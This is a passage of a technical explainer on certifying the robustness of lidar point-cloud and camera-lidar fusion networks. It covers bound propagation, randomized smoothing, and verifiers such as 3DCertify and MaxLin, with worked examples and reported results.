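# Certifying lidar point-cloud and camera-lidar fusion networks

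## Lidar networks, fusion networks and what a certificate states

Self-driving vehicles detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists with neural networks that take laser measurements as input, often together with camera images. Small changes to those measurements can change the network's output. Certification is the attempt to prove that no change in a stated set can do this. Researchers first developed it mainly for image classifiers and applied it to three-dimensional data only later. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presented 3DCertify as the first verifier for point-cloud networks.

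### How a lidar produces a point cloud

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after t seconds, the surface it hit is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 nanoseconds means a surface about 30 metres away. The pulse's horizontal and vertical angles give the direction. Distance and direction together fix one point with coordinates x, y and z, and the sensor sweeps its pulses across both angles until it has covered the scene, as *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes. The resulting set of points is a point cloud, and *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) gives its typical size as about 100,000 points. Many detectors also use each point's reflectance, the strength of the returned light.

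A file stores the points of a cloud in some sequence, but reordering them doesn't change the scene, so a network should give the same output for all n! orderings of n points. *Point Density-Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (Hu, Kuai and Waslander, 2022) points out that the sampling is non-uniform because laser beams spread apart with distance. A distant car may have only a handful of points, while a near one has hundreds. Occlusion and the object's pose make the density more uneven. The number of points also varies between sweeps, since a pulse that hits nothing within range produces no point. *Deep Learning for LiDAR Point Clouds in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a review, lists among the difficulties of detection that the sensor records only surfaces. The centre of a car usually lies in empty space, far from any measured point, so the network has to infer it.

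### PointNet, voxel-based detectors and fusion networks

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, dealt with the missing order in a way that most later designs borrow from. Their classifier works in three steps:

1. The same small network h turns each point, on its own, into a list of K features (K = 1,024 in a typical version).
2. A global max pool keeps, for each feature, the largest value found over all points.
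3. A classifier γ turns those K maxima into one score per class.

The network computes f(P) = γ(max h(pᵢ)), where the maximum is over all points pᵢ in the cloud P. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of the points, neither does f. On ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories, this basic design reached 87.1% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 45.0% with the points sorted and 24.2% with them unsorted. The full PointNet, which adds two modules to align the points and their features, reached 89.2%.

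PointNet classifies a single object already cut out of the scene. A detector for driving must first find the objects, among a hundred times as many points. Voxel-based networks do this by sorting the points into small boxes of space called voxels. In Zhou and Tuzel's VoxelNet, each voxel is 0.4 m high and 0.2 m wide and deep, and more than 90% are typically empty. A small PointNet-like module summarises the points in each occupied voxel. Convolutions, which slide one small filter over the whole grid, then combine neighbouring voxels, and a final stage outputs bounding boxes around the detected objects.

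*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) kept the grouping of points into voxels but replaced the slow convolutions with sparse ones, which skip locations that have no input. This saves a lot of computation, because a sweep fills only 5,000 to 8,000 voxels, roughly half a percent of the grid. The sparse layers compress the height axis until the data resemble an image of the scene from above. A region proposal network then scores a set of preset boxes at each location and corrects their position, size and heading. SECOND ran at 20 sweeps per second.

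*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) does not divide space by height. It divides the ground into cells of 0.16 m by 0.16 m and treats everything above a cell as one vertical column. A simplified PointNet encodes each column, the network writes the codes back to their places on the ground to form a "pseudo-image", and ordinary two-dimensional convolutions then detect objects in it. The network processes 62 sweeps per second. It accepts at most 12,000 columns per sweep and 100 points per column, and the software takes a random sample when either limit is exceeded. Finally, non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that overlap a better-scored one too much. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the shared volume of two boxes divided by their combined volume, although PointPillars computes it in the ground plane for this step. Newer detectors include both kinds that *FSHNet*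 (2025) distinguishes: dense detectors, which fill in the empty cells before the final stage, and sparse ones, which compute only on occupied voxels throughout.

A fusion network takes a camera image and a point cloud and outputs one set of detections. The camera adds colour and texture and, by Zhou and Tuzel's estimate, provides ten times as many measurements as the lidar. This extra information helps most with small and distant objects. In *All You Need for Object Detection*, Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) distinguish between fusing raw data, features and decisions.

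- Early fusion joins the two inputs before the main network. Usage varies here: *A Light Perspective for 3D Object Detection* (2025) means the raw measurements themselves, whereas *PF3Det* (2025) applies the term to methods that first extract information from the image and attach it to the lidar data.
- Intermediate fusion lets each sensor have its own feature extractor and merges the results. BEVFusion, a much-used example, converts both into features on one shared bird's-eye-view map.
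- Late fusion runs two complete detectors and combines their boxes. According to *DecoratingFusion* (2025), such systems still work when one sensor is missing, but they often perform worse because they combine so little information.

The stage at which a network fuses camera and lidar data affects how a proof can be built. In late fusion, one can bound the two detectors separately and then analyse the merging rule. In intermediate fusion, a disturbance in the image enters layers that also process the lidar features, so a proof has to account for both together. Fusion also requires the camera and lidar to be synchronised and calibrated to each other, which Zhou and Tuzel gave as a reason to do without the camera.

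### What a certificate is

Let f be a network, x an input and S(x) a set of changed versions of x. A certificate is a proof of the statement

**for all x′ in S(x), the property φ holds of f(x′).**

For classification, φ is usually "the predicted class is the same as for x". *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines S(P, t) as all point clouds that differ from P in at most t points, and requires g(P′) = g(P) for every P′ in it. Detection allows more choices of φ. One is "the output contains a box labelled *car* whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.5". Proving this does not rule out false alarms elsewhere in the scene, so a correct detection certificate can cover less than a reader expects.

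Each certificate applies to one input x. To describe a whole network, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified. The measure requires correct classification because a network that outputs "car" for every input is perfectly robust, even though it misclassifies every other object.

A certification procedure is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it certifies every true case. Certifying a whole range of rotations after testing a thousand angles is unsound, because the network may fail at an angle between two of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative. Exact methods are sound and complete, but when the paper was written none had been scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal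 activations. Conservative methods are sound but incomplete, so they may decline to certify even when no harmful change exists.

A failed attack does not prove that φ holds for every input in S(x), as a certificate does. An attack searches S(x) for an input that breaks φ. If it finds one, φ is false for that set, and no sound method can certify it. If it finds none, another attack may still find one. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks adapted to two defences based on adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, succeeded in 100% of cases. The true share of robust inputs lies between the share that a sound method certifies and the share that survives the best known attack, both of which can be measured.

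In robotics, "certifiable" has a different meaning. It describes algorithms for geometric estimation problems, such as finding the rotation and shift that best align two lidar scans. These problems have many local optima, so the algorithm also computes a lower bound on the achievable error. If the error of its solution equals that bound, the solution is provably the best one. The proof applies to an optimisation problem with fixed data. It does not involve a network or show what a detector would output if the points changed.

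### Bound propagation

The first family of methods analyzes the network itself, called the base network here to distinguish it from the altered versions below. Lorenz and colleagues describe a procedure that encloses all inputs in S(x) in a simple shape, pushes that shape through the network layer by layer, and checks that every output in the final shape has the right class. The resulting certificate is deterministic, meaning it holds with certainty, if the shape at each layer contains every value that inputs in S(x) can produce there.

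A PointNet with four points and one feature is small enough to analyze by hand. The feature is h(x, y, z) = max(0, x + y − z), and the classifier outputs "vehicle" if the pooled feature exceeds 2. If every coordinate of every point may change by up to 0.1, x + y − z can change by at most 0.3 in either direction.

| Point | Coordinates | Feature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
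| p₂ | (1, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| p₃ | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| p₄ | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled feature is at least the largest lower bound, 2.7, and at most the largest upper bound, 3.3. Since 2.7 is greater than 2, the answer "vehicle" is certified for all of the infinitely many displaced clouds. If each coordinate can change by up to ε, the lower bound is 3 − 3ε as long as p₃ has the largest lower bound, and it exceeds 2 for every ε below one third. At ε = 0.4 the certificate fails, and the answer can in fact change, since moving p₃ to (1.6, 0.6, 0.4) lowers the pooled feature to 1.8.

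The bounds here are exact, but they loosen when later layers combine quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose the network has a second feature identical to the first, and the score is m₁ − m₂ + 1, where m₁ and m₂ are the two pooled values. The score is always 1 because the pooled values are always equal. With ε = 0.2, each pooled value lies between 2.4 and 3.6. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated, so it gives 2.4 − 3.6 + 1 = −0.2 as the lowest possible score. If a positive score means "vehicle", the method cannot certify this network, even though its prediction never changes.

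Linear relaxations reduce this loss. They give each quantity lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the input rather than fixed numbers, so shared terms can cancel. For ε = 0.2, p₃ gives the maximum wherever the points move, so both pooled values equal x₃ + y₃ − z₃ and their difference is zero. The remaining loss comes from nonlinear steps. A ReLU, the function max(0, a), bends at zero. If a can range from l < 0 to u > 0, a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds the function from above, but the area between them includes values that never occur. Maxima over many points are even harder to bound tightly, and a lidar network may take them over thousands of points.

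### Randomized smoothing

The second family avoids reasoning about layers. Take any classifier f, add random noise to the input many times, and let the outputs vote. The vote defines a new classifier g, the smoothed network:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose f returns class A on noisy versions of x with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, where pA is at least pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every input at a Euclidean distance less than R from x, where

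**R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For a point cloud, x lists the coordinates of every point. Suppose σ = 0.1 m, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, R is 0.05 · 2.56, or about 0.128 m. R limits the displacement of the whole cloud, measured as the square root of the sum of the points' squared displacements. If only one point moves, it can move almost 13 cm. If 1,000 points move equally far, each can move only 0.128/√1000 m, or about 4 mm.

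The proof for two classes considers all classifiers that return A on noisy copies of x with probability pA. The one whose probability of returning A falls most when the input shifts by δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Because this worst case is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone. The smoothed version of a particular network may well be robust beyond that radius.

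The randomized smoothing theorem does not depend on how f is built. This makes it attractive for detectors with sparse convolutions and for fusion networks, where bound propagation needs a rule for each kind of layer. COMMIT, a certification method for camera-lidar fusion, uses randomized smoothing. For numerical outputs, such as box coordinates, an average or a median replaces the vote.

The certificate covers only the smoothed network g, so a vehicle must run g to get the guarantee, which means evaluating the base network f many times per sweep. Running PointPillars 100 times in sequence, at 62 runs per second, would take about 1.6 seconds, though parallel hardware can shorten this. Certifying takes far more evaluations. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They certified 49% of their ImageNet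 test images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share fell to 12%.

Sampling also makes the certificate statistical. The true pA is unknown, so the procedure computes a lower confidence bound from the samples and accepts a small probability α that the bound is wrong. With α = 0.001, up to one certification in a thousand may be false on average. Zhang and colleagues consider this insufficient for security-critical systems that classify constantly. A car that certified ten sweeps a second could produce up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. Choosing a much smaller α weakens this objection, and certified accuracy hardly depended on α in the ImageNet experiments. The dependence on g is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues' own method gives deterministic certificates by voting over fixed subsets of the points, but these also apply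 to the voting system and not to the network inside it.

Gaussian noise with the same σ everywhere certifies only balls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other noise distributions to certify other shapes, and results showing the limits of smoothing.

### Input changes that need separate proofs

Everything depends on S(x), and for lidar the relevant sets differ so much that a proof for one rarely carries over to another.

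**Displacement** lets each point move slightly and independently of the others, while the number of points stays the same. Measurement noise is the natural example. The set of allowed inputs is a box or ball around the original coordinates, as in the worked PointNet example.

A **transformation** moves all points together and is described by a few parameters, such as a rotation angle. The literature calls these semantic transformations. They can move points a long way, since a one-degree rotation around the sensor shifts a point 50 m away by 87 cm. A displacement set large enough to contain that rotation would also contain clouds in which every point has moved 87 cm in its own direction, leaving no car recognisable. A certificate for rotations does not cover a single point moving alone.

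**Addition and deletion.** The cloud gains or loses points, and an added point may lie anywhere. Zhang and colleagues measure the change as d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|, where |P| is the number of points in P. Deleting three points out of 1,000 gives 1,000 − 997 = 3, and replacing one gives 1,000 − 999 = 1, however far the replacement is from the original. A bound on displacement does not protect against added or deleted points. In the PointNet example above, no shift of less than a third of a unit changes the answer, but deleting p₃ lowers the pooled feature to 1.5, and the network no longer answers "vehicle".

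**Corruption of a sensor.** A fusion system takes an image and a point cloud as input. An attacker or a fault may replace part or all of one while the other stays intact. The change can be any size but is limited in where it occurs, so a proof has to rely on the sensor that still works.

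## When every point may move a little

For independent displacement, researchers usually limit the change in each coordinate to ε. The set of allowed inputs for a cloud P with points p₁, …, pₙ is then

**S(P, ε) = all clouds p′₁, …, p′ₙ in which each coordinate of p′ⱼ differs from the same coordinate of pⱼ by at most ε.**

Every point has its own cube of half-width ε, and together the cubes form a box with 3n dimensions. The results below all use ModelNet40 objects, centred and scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. On that scale, ε = 0.01 would let each point of a car 4.5 m long move about 2.5 cm either way along each axis.

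If each coordinate of an n-point cloud may change by up to ε, the possible clouds form a box whose corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√(3n) from the original cloud. For 1,024 points and ε = 0.01, that distance is about 0.55. A smoothing certificate covers a Euclidean ball centered on the original cloud, so it would need a radius of about 0.55 to include the box. Bound propagation starts from the box itself.

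### Carrying the box through PointNet

Most verifiers for PointNet build on DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) developed for neural networks in general in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. For every neuron, DeepPoly keeps a numerical lower and upper bound, as well as a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the neurons in the preceding layer.

The PointNet that Lorenz and colleagues certified applies five layers to each point, which turn its 3 coordinates into 1,024 features. A global max pool follows, and three more layers turn the 1,024 maxima into class scores. DeepPoly handles the parts as follows:

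1. Linear layers need no approximation, because a linear function of linear functions is linear.
2. A ReLU whose input a can be negative or positive gets the usual straight line as its upper bound. The lower bound is either 0 or a, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.
3. For a max pool y = max(x₁, …, xₙ), the lower bound is y ≥ xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input with the highest lower bound. The upper bound is a constant, the highest value that any of the inputs can reach.
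4. At the output, DeepPoly looks for the smallest possible difference between the score of the correct class and that of each other class. It replaces every neuron by its linear bound, layer by layer, until only the point coordinates remain. A linear expression with coefficients wᵢ is smallest over the box at its value for the original cloud minus ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. If this minimum is positive for every wrong class, the prediction is certified.

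Backward substitution in step 4 cancels shared terms, but the constant in step 3 prevents this for pooled features. Once DeepPoly replaces a pooled feature with a number, the expression no longer includes the feature's dependence on its points, so that dependence cannot cancel against other features that depend on the same points.

More points make the bounds after max pooling looser. If one point has a far higher feature value than all others, the maximum is that value and no approximation is necessary. On a densely sampled surface, though, neighbouring points have nearly equal features, so their ranges overlap and any of them could give the maximum. The pooled upper bound is also the highest upper bound of any point, so a single loose bound is enough to loosen it. Lorenz and colleagues plotted the average gap between DeepPoly's lower and upper bounds after each layer and found that it began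 to widen sharply after the max pool. The problem had been less apparent in image networks, where a max pool typically combines only a few values, such as a 2 × 2 patch.

### 3DCertify's bound on the maximum

3DCertify replaces the constant upper bound with a linear function to keep the link between the pooled feature and the points. For example, if y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1], DeepPoly's bounds are x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. 3DCertify keeps the lower bound, which is already linear, and finds a better upper bound in four steps.

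The dominance check tests whether one input is always larger than all the others. If so, y equals that input and the bound is exact. If x₁ were in [−1, −0.1], x₂ would always be larger, since it never falls below 0. In the example, the check fails because x₁ can be 0.25 while x₂ is 0.

**Convex hull.** There are two cases, y = x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂, and y = x₂ where x₂ ≥ x₁. Treating each case separately through the rest of the network would be exact, but the number of combinations explodes. 3DCertify instead computes the convex hull of the two cases, the smallest convex shape that contains both. It uses the double description method, an algorithm that converts between a shape's corners and the inequalities that describe it. Over the rectangle of possible inputs, y has these values at the corners:

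| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Two planes, each through three of these corners, bound the hull from above, which gives y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2·x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂.

**Choice of one bound.** DeepPoly can store only one upper function per neuron. 3DCertify computes the highest value of each candidate over the rectangle, which is 1.25 for the first and 1 for the second, and keeps the one with the smaller value. The result is

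**x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂.**

The highest possible value of y is still 1, so the interval for y has not changed, but the average distance between the two functions over the rectangle falls from 0.5 to 0.125. This helps in later layers. Suppose the network has a second pooled feature y′ identical to y, and a later layer computes y − y′, which is always 0. Since y′ ≥ x₂, DeepPoly's constant gives y − y′ ≤ 1 − x₂, which can be as large as 1. The new bound gives y − y′ ≤ 0.25 − 0.25·x₂, which is never more than 0.25.

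The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method can't be applied directly to hundreds of points. 3DCertify instead divides the inputs into groups of up to ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and uses the group maxima as inputs to the next round. With groups of eight, 1,024 points need four rounds with 128, 16, 2 and 1 groups, so 3DCertify bounds 147 small maxima for each of the 1,024 features.

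In theory, one hull over all inputs would be tighter than this recursion. Lorenz and colleagues tested group sizes of 4, 8 and 12 on 64-point clouds and certified 93.5% of objects each time, but the average time per object rose from 56 to 76 to 119 seconds. Larger groups took more than three hours per cloud. They describe the relaxation as provably more precise than earlier work, but also write that theory cannot always establish a gain over DeepPoly, so the evidence for a gain is mainly experimental.

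### How much the tighter bound certifies

To isolate the effect of pooling, Lorenz and colleagues changed only the max-pool relaxation and tested clouds of 16 to 1,024 points, training a separate network for each cloud size. The input set was a rotation of up to 3° in either direction about the vertical axis. 3DCertify has a separate relaxation for rotations, and the verifier had to handle the whole range of angles at once, without splitting it.

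| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

A third relaxation, taken from the image verifier CNN-Cert, never certified more than 6.7%.

These percentages cover only the objects that the network classifies correctly in a random sample of 100 from the test set, so they are higher than certified accuracy. The samples are small. The percentages for 256 points correspond to 60 and 46 certified objects out of 90, and those for 1,024 points correspond to 33 and 25 out of 89. Both relaxations were tested on the same objects, so the difference between them is better supported than either percentage is as an estimate for all of ModelNet40.

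The gain is largest at 256 points, and 3DCertify still loses most of its certificates by 1,024 points. Part of the decline could come from the networks, since each point count has its own. But accuracy doesn't fall as points are added, and one would expect such a decline from a pooling bound that loosens with the number of inputs.

When points move independently, attacks give some idea of how much robustness the verifiers miss. *3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) used a binary search to find the largest ε that a verifier could certify for each object, and compared the average with the displacement that an attack needed. On a five-layer PointNet with 64 points and average pooling, 3DCertify reached an average ε of 0.0080 and the paper's own verifier reached 0.0122, while the PGD attack, which repeatedly moves points in the direction that raises the network's error, needed 0.0222.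 On a nine-layer version, the figures were 0.0034, 0.0044 and 0.0166. The average true limit lies between the certified and attacked values, which differ by almost a factor of four for the deeper network.

### Training a network for certification

Changing the network can help more than tightening the verifier. Lorenz and colleagues trained PointNet in three ways and tried to certify each version against independent displacement with ε = 0.01. Natural training uses the original clouds. Adversarial training moves each cloud's points in a direction that raises the network's error and trains on the result; they used a fast single-step version. Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends the whole box through the network by interval arithmetic at each training step. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other scores, and IBP adjusts the weights to improve this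 worst case.

They also compared the max pool with an average pool, which takes the mean of each feature over all points. An average is linear, so DeepPoly represents it exactly for any number of points.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 64 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Natural | 85.7% | 86.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 85.6% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
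| Max | IBP | 77.6% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | Natural | 81.9% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 80.7% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Average | IBP | 72.7% | 72.6% | 85.3% | 76.7% |

The adversarial rows show most directly how max pooling hurts certification. From 64 to 256 points, the certified share barely changes with average pooling but drops from 22.2% to 3.2% with max pooling, even though the max-pooling network's accuracy rises slightly.

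IBP reverses the order, giving the max-pooled network both the higher accuracy and the higher certified share. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to intervals being less precise for average pooling. The interval for a maximum is never wider than the widest input interval, however many inputs there are, so if training keeps the interval for every point narrow, the pooled interval stays narrow too. This fits their results when they repeated the experiment with 2,048 points, where accuracy was 77.4% and 94.9% of the correctly classified objects were certified.

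Training for certification lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points on 64-point clouds, even when the clouds are undisturbed. Multiplying accuracy by the certified share gives a rough estimate of certified accuracy. For the IBP-trained max-pool network, this is 71% at 64 points and 73% at 2,048, against 19% for adversarial training at 64 points. On this measure IBP is clearly better, provided that ε = 0.01 is the displacement that matters. Mu and colleagues had more trouble with large clouds. On their nine-layer network with 512 points, 3DCertify stopped after a few objects, and for the ten they did verify, each step of the binary search took an average of 487 seconds.

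All these objects are also easier than a lidar's view of a car, because ModelNet40 clouds cover the whole surface of one complete object.

### MaxLin

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the convex hulls by a formula. Their verifier, MaxLin, needs only the ranges [lₖ, uₖ] of the inputs to the max pool. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper bound uᵢ, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper bound. If lᵢ ≥ uⱼ, then xᵢ dominates and y = xᵢ. Otherwise

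**y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ).**

This line equals uⱼ when xᵢ is at its lowest and uᵢ when xᵢ is at its highest. It is a valid upper bound because no other input can exceed uⱼ, and the line never falls below either uⱼ or xᵢ. For the lower bound, MaxLin uses the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

In the example with x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1], the formula gives y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify finds through a convex hull. However, MaxLin bounds the maximum over all points in one step instead of working in groups, so approximation errors do not build up over several rounds.

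Xiao and colleagues also prove that MaxLin's formula for the upper bound gives the smallest possible volume between the linear bounds of the ReLU and max pool together, provided the ReLU has the usual straight-line upper bound. Earlier work tried to minimise this volume for the max pool alone, but in PointNet a ReLU comes directly before the max pool, and its approximation affects the result. In practice, Ti-Lin, an earlier method that is optimal for the max pool alone, certified 2.27% of objects on clouds of 128 points, while plain DeepPoly certified 4.55%.

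The PointNet test used 3DCertify's naturally trained networks, 100 random ModelNet40 objects and an ε of 0.005, half of that in the training experiment.

| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | MaxLin | Seconds per object, 3DCertify | Seconds per object, MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.73% | 74.03% | 74.03% | 18 | 11 |
| 32 | 54.88% | 58.54% | 64.63% | 35 | 18 |
| 64 | 32.56% | 40.70% | 47.67% | 96 | 37 |
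| 128 | 4.55% | 11.36% | 14.77% | 207 | 86 |
| 256 | 1.12% | 4.49% | 4.49% | 495 | 200 |

The percentages match whole numbers of objects out of totals of 77 to 89, so they too appear to leave out misclassified objects. MaxLin certifies at least as many objects as 3DCertify at every size and takes about half the time. At 256 points, the two tie at what looks like four objects out of 89. Xiao and colleagues attribute the ties at 16 and 256 points to a displacement too small to separate the methods. That is plausible for 16 points, but at 256 all of the methods fail to certify almost every object, so a smaller ε would be a better test.

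MaxLin's formula also shows why a better upper bound helps less as clouds grow. The slope, (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), shrinks as the two highest upper bounds get closer. It is 0.75 in the example, but if the second-highest upper bound were 0.98 instead of 0.25, the slope would be 0.02 and the bound would be nearly DeepPoly's constant. With hundreds of points on a smooth surface, the two highest upper bounds will often be that close.

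One way around this is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and verifies each separately. Even for image networks with small max pools, this takes a lot of memory or time. *CAPM* (2024), which proposes another bound for such networks, reports that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this type, needs more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. On one image network, Xiao and colleagues found that MaxLin was up to 96 times faster than α,β-CROWN and certified more images.

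*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies a majority vote instead of tightening these bounds. Its method, FreqCert, uses a Fourier transform on a graph of the points to draw overlapping subsets from the cloud, and the base network classifies each subset. A closed formula gives the Euclidean displacement that cannot change the majority. The evaluation includes ModelNet40. FreqCert's results can't be ranked against the table above, because its certificate covers the vote over subsets, whereas MaxLin's covers a single run of PointNet. The input sets also differ, since FreqCert uses a Euclidean ball instead of the box.

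### T-Nets

None of the PointNet results in 3DCertify or MaxLin cover the full design of Qi and colleagues, which includes two alignment modules called T-Nets. Each T-Net is a small network that processes the whole cloud and outputs a matrix. PointNet multiplies every point by the first matrix, which can turn the object towards a standard orientation, and later multiplies the features by the second. Lorenz and colleagues left T-Nets out because verifiers based on linear relaxations had no efficient bounds for them.

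Mu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the multiplication. An ordinary layer multiplies its uncertain inputs by fixed weights, so its output is linear. After a T-Net, a new coordinate is

x′ = t₁x + t₂y + t₃z,

where the matrix entries t₁, t₂ and t₃ also depend on the points. If the points move, both factors in each product change.

A product of two bounded quantities still has simple linear bounds. Let t lie in [0.9, 1.1] and x in [0.4, 0.6]. Since t − 0.9 and x − 0.4 are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying out (t − 0.9)(x − 0.4) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound below, and (t − 0.9)(0.6 − x) ≥ 0 gives the upper one in the same way:

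**0.4·t + 0.9·x − 0.36 ≤ t·x ≤ 0.6·t + 0.9·x − 0.54.**

At the midpoint, t = 1 and x = 0.5, the true product is 0.5 and the bounds are 0.49 and 0.51. The distance between the bounds is 0.2·(t − 0.9), which is at most 0.04. Plain intervals would give 0.36 to 0.66, a width of 0.30. In general, the largest distance equals the width of one range times the width of the other, so it shrinks quickly for small displacements and grows quickly if either range is loose. A T-Net has its own global max pool, so the bounds on its matrix entries include all the looseness from that step, and those entries affect every point in the cloud.

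Mu and colleagues applied these bounds to T-Nets in 2022. They took the bounds from a verifier for transformers, which also multiply uncertain quantities. At the product, their method inserts bounds already expressed in terms of the input coordinates, so it doesn't have to trace both factors back through the network again. One step of the binary search took 128 seconds on a nine-layer full PointNet with 1,024 points and max pooling. Including T-Nets raised the training accuracy of a 13-layer network from 74.1% to 81.3%.

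The bound on the product is sound, but the certificates for the complete networks may not be. For a max pool without a dominant input, the paper gives the upper bound y ≤ xₖ, where xₖ is the input with the highest upper bound. In the example above, this means y ≤ x₂, which is false when x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, because the maximum is then 0.25. If the software follows the printed rule, its results for max-pooled networks aren't proofs. The T-Net that Mu and colleagues describe also contains a max pool, so the same doubt applies to full networks that use average pooling elsewhere.

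The reported radii are also surprisingly large. The average certified ε ranged from about 0.004 to 0.015 without T-Nets and from 0.11 to 0.55 with them, even though the extra multiplication should make certification harder. In a sphere of radius 1, moving every coordinate by up to 0.55 is enough to turn many objects into quite different shapes. The attack they used for comparison also needed much larger displacements on the networks with T-Nets, so the T-Nets may have made the networks more robust, or the attack may have worked poorly. They left out the PGD attack here because it succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases.

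MaxLin's formula could replace the faulty max-pool rule without changing the bounds on the products. Xiao and colleagues didn't test that combination.

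## When the whole object is rotated or deformed

Rotating an object by 3° about its vertical axis moves its outermost points by about 0.05 when the object is scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. A box around each point would need a half-width of about 0.05 to contain this movement, five times the ε = 0.01 at which 3DCertify could not certify any objects on a naturally trained PointNet. Yet 3DCertify certifies 93.5% of 64-point objects against every rotation of up to 3°. The rotations form only a single curve inside the 192-dimensional box, and the angle θ determines the position on that curve, so a useful proof has to keep track of θ.

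### Bounding a rotation by straight lines

Lorenz and colleagues' method, Taylor3D, computes two linear functions of the angle θ for each coordinate of each point. These functions enclose the true coordinate at every angle in a given interval. DeepPoly then substitutes backwards one step further than it does for displacement, until θ is the only variable left. The final check is easy because a linear function of θ is smallest at one end of the interval.

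A rotation about the vertical z-axis takes the point (x, y, z) to

**x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ, z′ = z.**

Taylor3D bounds each of these functions, written f(θ) here, in four steps:

1. It expands f around the middle t of the interval: f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t)·f′(t) + R(θ). The first two terms are a straight line, and R is the error.
2. It writes the error in Lagrange's form, R(θ) = ½(θ − t)²·f″(ξ), where ξ is some unknown angle between t and θ.
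3. Since ξ is unknown, it inserts the whole interval for ξ and for θ and evaluates the expression by interval arithmetic. This gives two constants, L and U, with L ≤ R(θ) ≤ U.
4. The straight line plus L is the lower bound, and the straight line plus U is the upper bound.

Interval arithmetic may overestimate the range of R, but it never leaves out a possible value, so the bounds are sound.

Take the point (1, 1, 1) and all angles from −90° to 90°. The middle is 0, and the first coordinate is x′ = 1 − θ + R, where

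R = ½(−cos ξ + sin ξ)·θ².

Over this interval cos ξ lies in [0, 1] and sin ξ in [−1, 1], so the bracket lies in [−2, 1]. Since θ² is at most π²/4, the error lies in [−π²/4, π²/8], or about −2.47 to 1.23. At θ = 0 the point has not moved, so x′ is exactly 1, but the bounds only guarantee a value between −1.47 and 2.23. These bounds are useless because x′ stays between −1 and 1.41 over the whole half-turn.

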